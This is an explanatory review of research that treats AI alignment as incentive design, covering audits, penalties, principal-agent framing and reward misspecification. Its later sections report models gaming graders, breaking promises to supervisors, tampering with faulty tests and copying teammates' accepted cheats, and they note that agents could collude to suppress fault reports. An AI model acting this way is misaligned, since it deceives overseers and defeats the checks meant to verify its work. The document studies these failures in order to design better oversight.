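If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw no fault scores 5/9 on average by saying so and 1/3 by lying. An agent that saw a fault scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by lying, so honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The planner also offsets each agent's private gain from using the data and forbids any action other than the one it recommends. If agents differ in their private motives, the planner can multiply the scores until the gain from honesty outweighs those motives.

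Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of, provided that agents of different types hold different beliefs about one another. But the planner has to know what each type believes, and honesty is not the only equilibrium. If agent 1 always reports no fault and agent 2 always reports a fault, neither gains by changing its report alone, and the planner never uses the data. The agents could also agree never to report a fault. Each would then score 7/9, more than the 2/3 they average when honest, though each would have an incentive to break the agreement.

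Coupled rewards, which make one agent's reward depend on another's action, can correct biases that the planner cannot observe. Suppose two agents estimate a quantity that both can observe, and each loses the square of the distance between its estimate and the one it prefers. Agent 1 prefers an estimate that is 1 too high, and agent 2 prefers one that is 1 too low. The planner knows only that the biases are equal and opposite. If it fines each agent 4.5 times the square of the gap between their estimates, they settle at 0.1 above and 0.1 below the truth. A larger fine would bring them closer to the truth. But if both agents preferred to be 1 too high, both would estimate 1 too high and pay no fine. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the planner does not know how the biases are related.

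A planner can also appoint a weaker model to monitor a stronger one, but the monitor may be biased too. Suppose the stronger agent has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and no bias otherwise, while the monitor has a bias of 0.1 and can see the agent's bias. A monitor that can only approve or reject the agent will approve it in both cases, for an average squared error of 0.09p. A monitor that can set the agent's rewards will steer it to the monitor's own preferred action, for a squared error of 0.01. Letting the monitor set rewards is worthwhile only if p is more than 1/9.

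### Penalties and the chance of detection

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of equilibrium design. It starts from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. The planner sets rewards, penalties and audits so that behaving well is in the agents' interest, instead of trying to give them good values.

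Suppose an agent gains 5 credits from a violation and the planner catches one violation in ten. To deter the agent, the expected penalty must be more than 5 credits, so the penalty must be more than 50. If the agent has only 20 credits to lose, the planner has to catch more than one violation in four. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) also finds that frequent audits help, in experiments mostly on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

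Mistaken audits raise the penalty needed for deterrence, because they make honest work risky too. If the planner also wrongly penalises one honest job in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 55.6. An honest agent then loses about 0.56 per job on average, and will turn down any job that earns less than that.

These calculations assume a fixed chance of detection. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the auditor is also an agent, and it stops looking if it rarely finds anything. When neither side has a reason to change, the rates are

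share of good conduct = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + charge for a false alarm)

audit rate = gain from a violation / penalty for a caught violation

Suppose an auditor earns 10 for each violation it catches, pays 1 per audit and is not charged for false alarms. If an agent gains 5 from a violation and pays a penalty of 50 when caught, the auditor checks 10% of the work and 10% of the work contains violations. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate to 5% but leaves the violation rate at 10%. To reduce violations, the planner has to pay the auditor more per catch or commit to an audit rate of its own.

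This equilibrium is also unstable, so learning agents may not settle there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjusted the rewards during training. A solver, based on a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote a program or declined to answer, and an auditor could propose a test that it predicted the program would fail. An algorithm chose among eight reward schedules based on how well each had recently served the planner. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all samples, but stayed near 60% under fixed rewards.

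On 400 tasks from another benchmark, the solver gave wrong answers 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a fixed reward for correct answers. But it solved fewer tasks, because it declined more often. Each method had only one training run, so the results are preliminary evidence that adjusting rewards helps.

### Treating AI systems as principals and agents

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that a supervisor model and the models it gives subtasks to have this relationship. The supervisor cannot see everything in the other models' context windows, and it cannot work out their goals from their weights. If those goals differ from its own, the result is agency loss, the gap between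 what the principal wanted and what it got.

The argument for this framing is that economists have already identified two causes of agency loss and studied remedies for each. The principal needs better screening before it delegates if the agent hides what it knows or what kind of agent it is, and monitoring or payment by results if the agent hides what it does. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can't see whether a worker makes an effort. The worker finds either $500 or $2,000 of gold, and effort raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. With a fixed wage, the worker makes no effort and the owner earns $1,000 on average. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes effort worthwhile and raises the owner's average earnings to about $1,433.

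The analogy is weaker when the problem is not a conflict of goals. A model that misjudges its own costs will mislead its supervisor even if it is trying to help, and a bonus would not correct its estimate. The mine owner also has two advantages that a planner may lack: the worker wants money, and the gold is exactly what the owner wants.

### When the measure is wrong

A planner that pays for results has to pay for something it can measure. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy), reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a planner that wants working software may pay for programs that pass tests.

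Suppose fixing a bug costs an agent 4 and leads to a pass 80% of the time, because one of the tests is unreliable. Cheating costs only 1 and always leads to a pass, but the agent's reluctance to cheat is equivalent to a further cost of 6. At a payment of 10 per pass, fixing the bug earns 8 − 4 = 4 and cheating earns 10 − 7 = 3, so the agent fixes the bug. At a payment of 20, fixing earns 16 − 4 = 12 and cheating earns 20 − 7 = 13, so the higher payment leads the agent to cheat.

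Agents that each bear the whole of a shared loss will minimise that loss as the planner's formula defines it, even where the formula is wrong. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well.

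### Training that favours the grader

A model can learn to score well without aiming for a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this aim in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their work in training. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model's style followed the grader's preference in both cases, that preference influenced the model more than the other authority's did.

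The experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Each version had 36 variants, covering three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions of disagreement. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

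The next test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although using it was the way to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so its behaviour changed because it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

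Training a model to exploit its tests had a similar effect. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The o3 result comes from a single training run of an older model and mostly from short coding tasks, some of which showed a weaker increase. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes such reward-seeking more likely.

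### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn from each other what the planner will accept. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass it. The instructions forbade them to tamper with tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the wrong test, or report the error.

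Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, but 33% of agents in teams did in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which in effect described what the planner would reward. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents when it was removed.

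Once the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

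Agents lost nothing by copying a rejected cheat, because honest code also failed the faulty test and the automatic labels counted it as rejected too. Under Becker's model, we would expect little deterrence here. A planner that wants agents to report faulty tests has to count such a report as a success.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where no work was labelled. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one recorded as accepted.

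Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the first 14 experiments used only one model, gpt-5.6-luna. The effect of an accepted cheat also appeared in the other OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Incentives without good motives

Defenders of the economic approach reply that incentives do not depend on good motives. Bergemann and colleagues note that an auctioneer can raise revenue without knowing how a bidder's brain works. An agent's "preferences" may be just a compact description of its choices, and a payment rule requires only that those choices respond to payments in a stable way. Agents do not have to understand the rule, because training can reinforce the behaviour it rewards.

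Højmark and colleagues' results partly support this reply. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. A planner with an accurate grader could get honest behaviour from such a model without making it value honesty. The early version would be harder to steer this way, because its behaviour depended much less on what it thought the grader would reward.

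But the same responsiveness is dangerous when the grader is wrong or absent. In Vaid's experiments, the automatic check rewarded cheating, and the models that responded to it cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the written rule instead, so its disposition made up for the faulty check. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. That would give agents a better incentive, but only if the hidden tests are correct.
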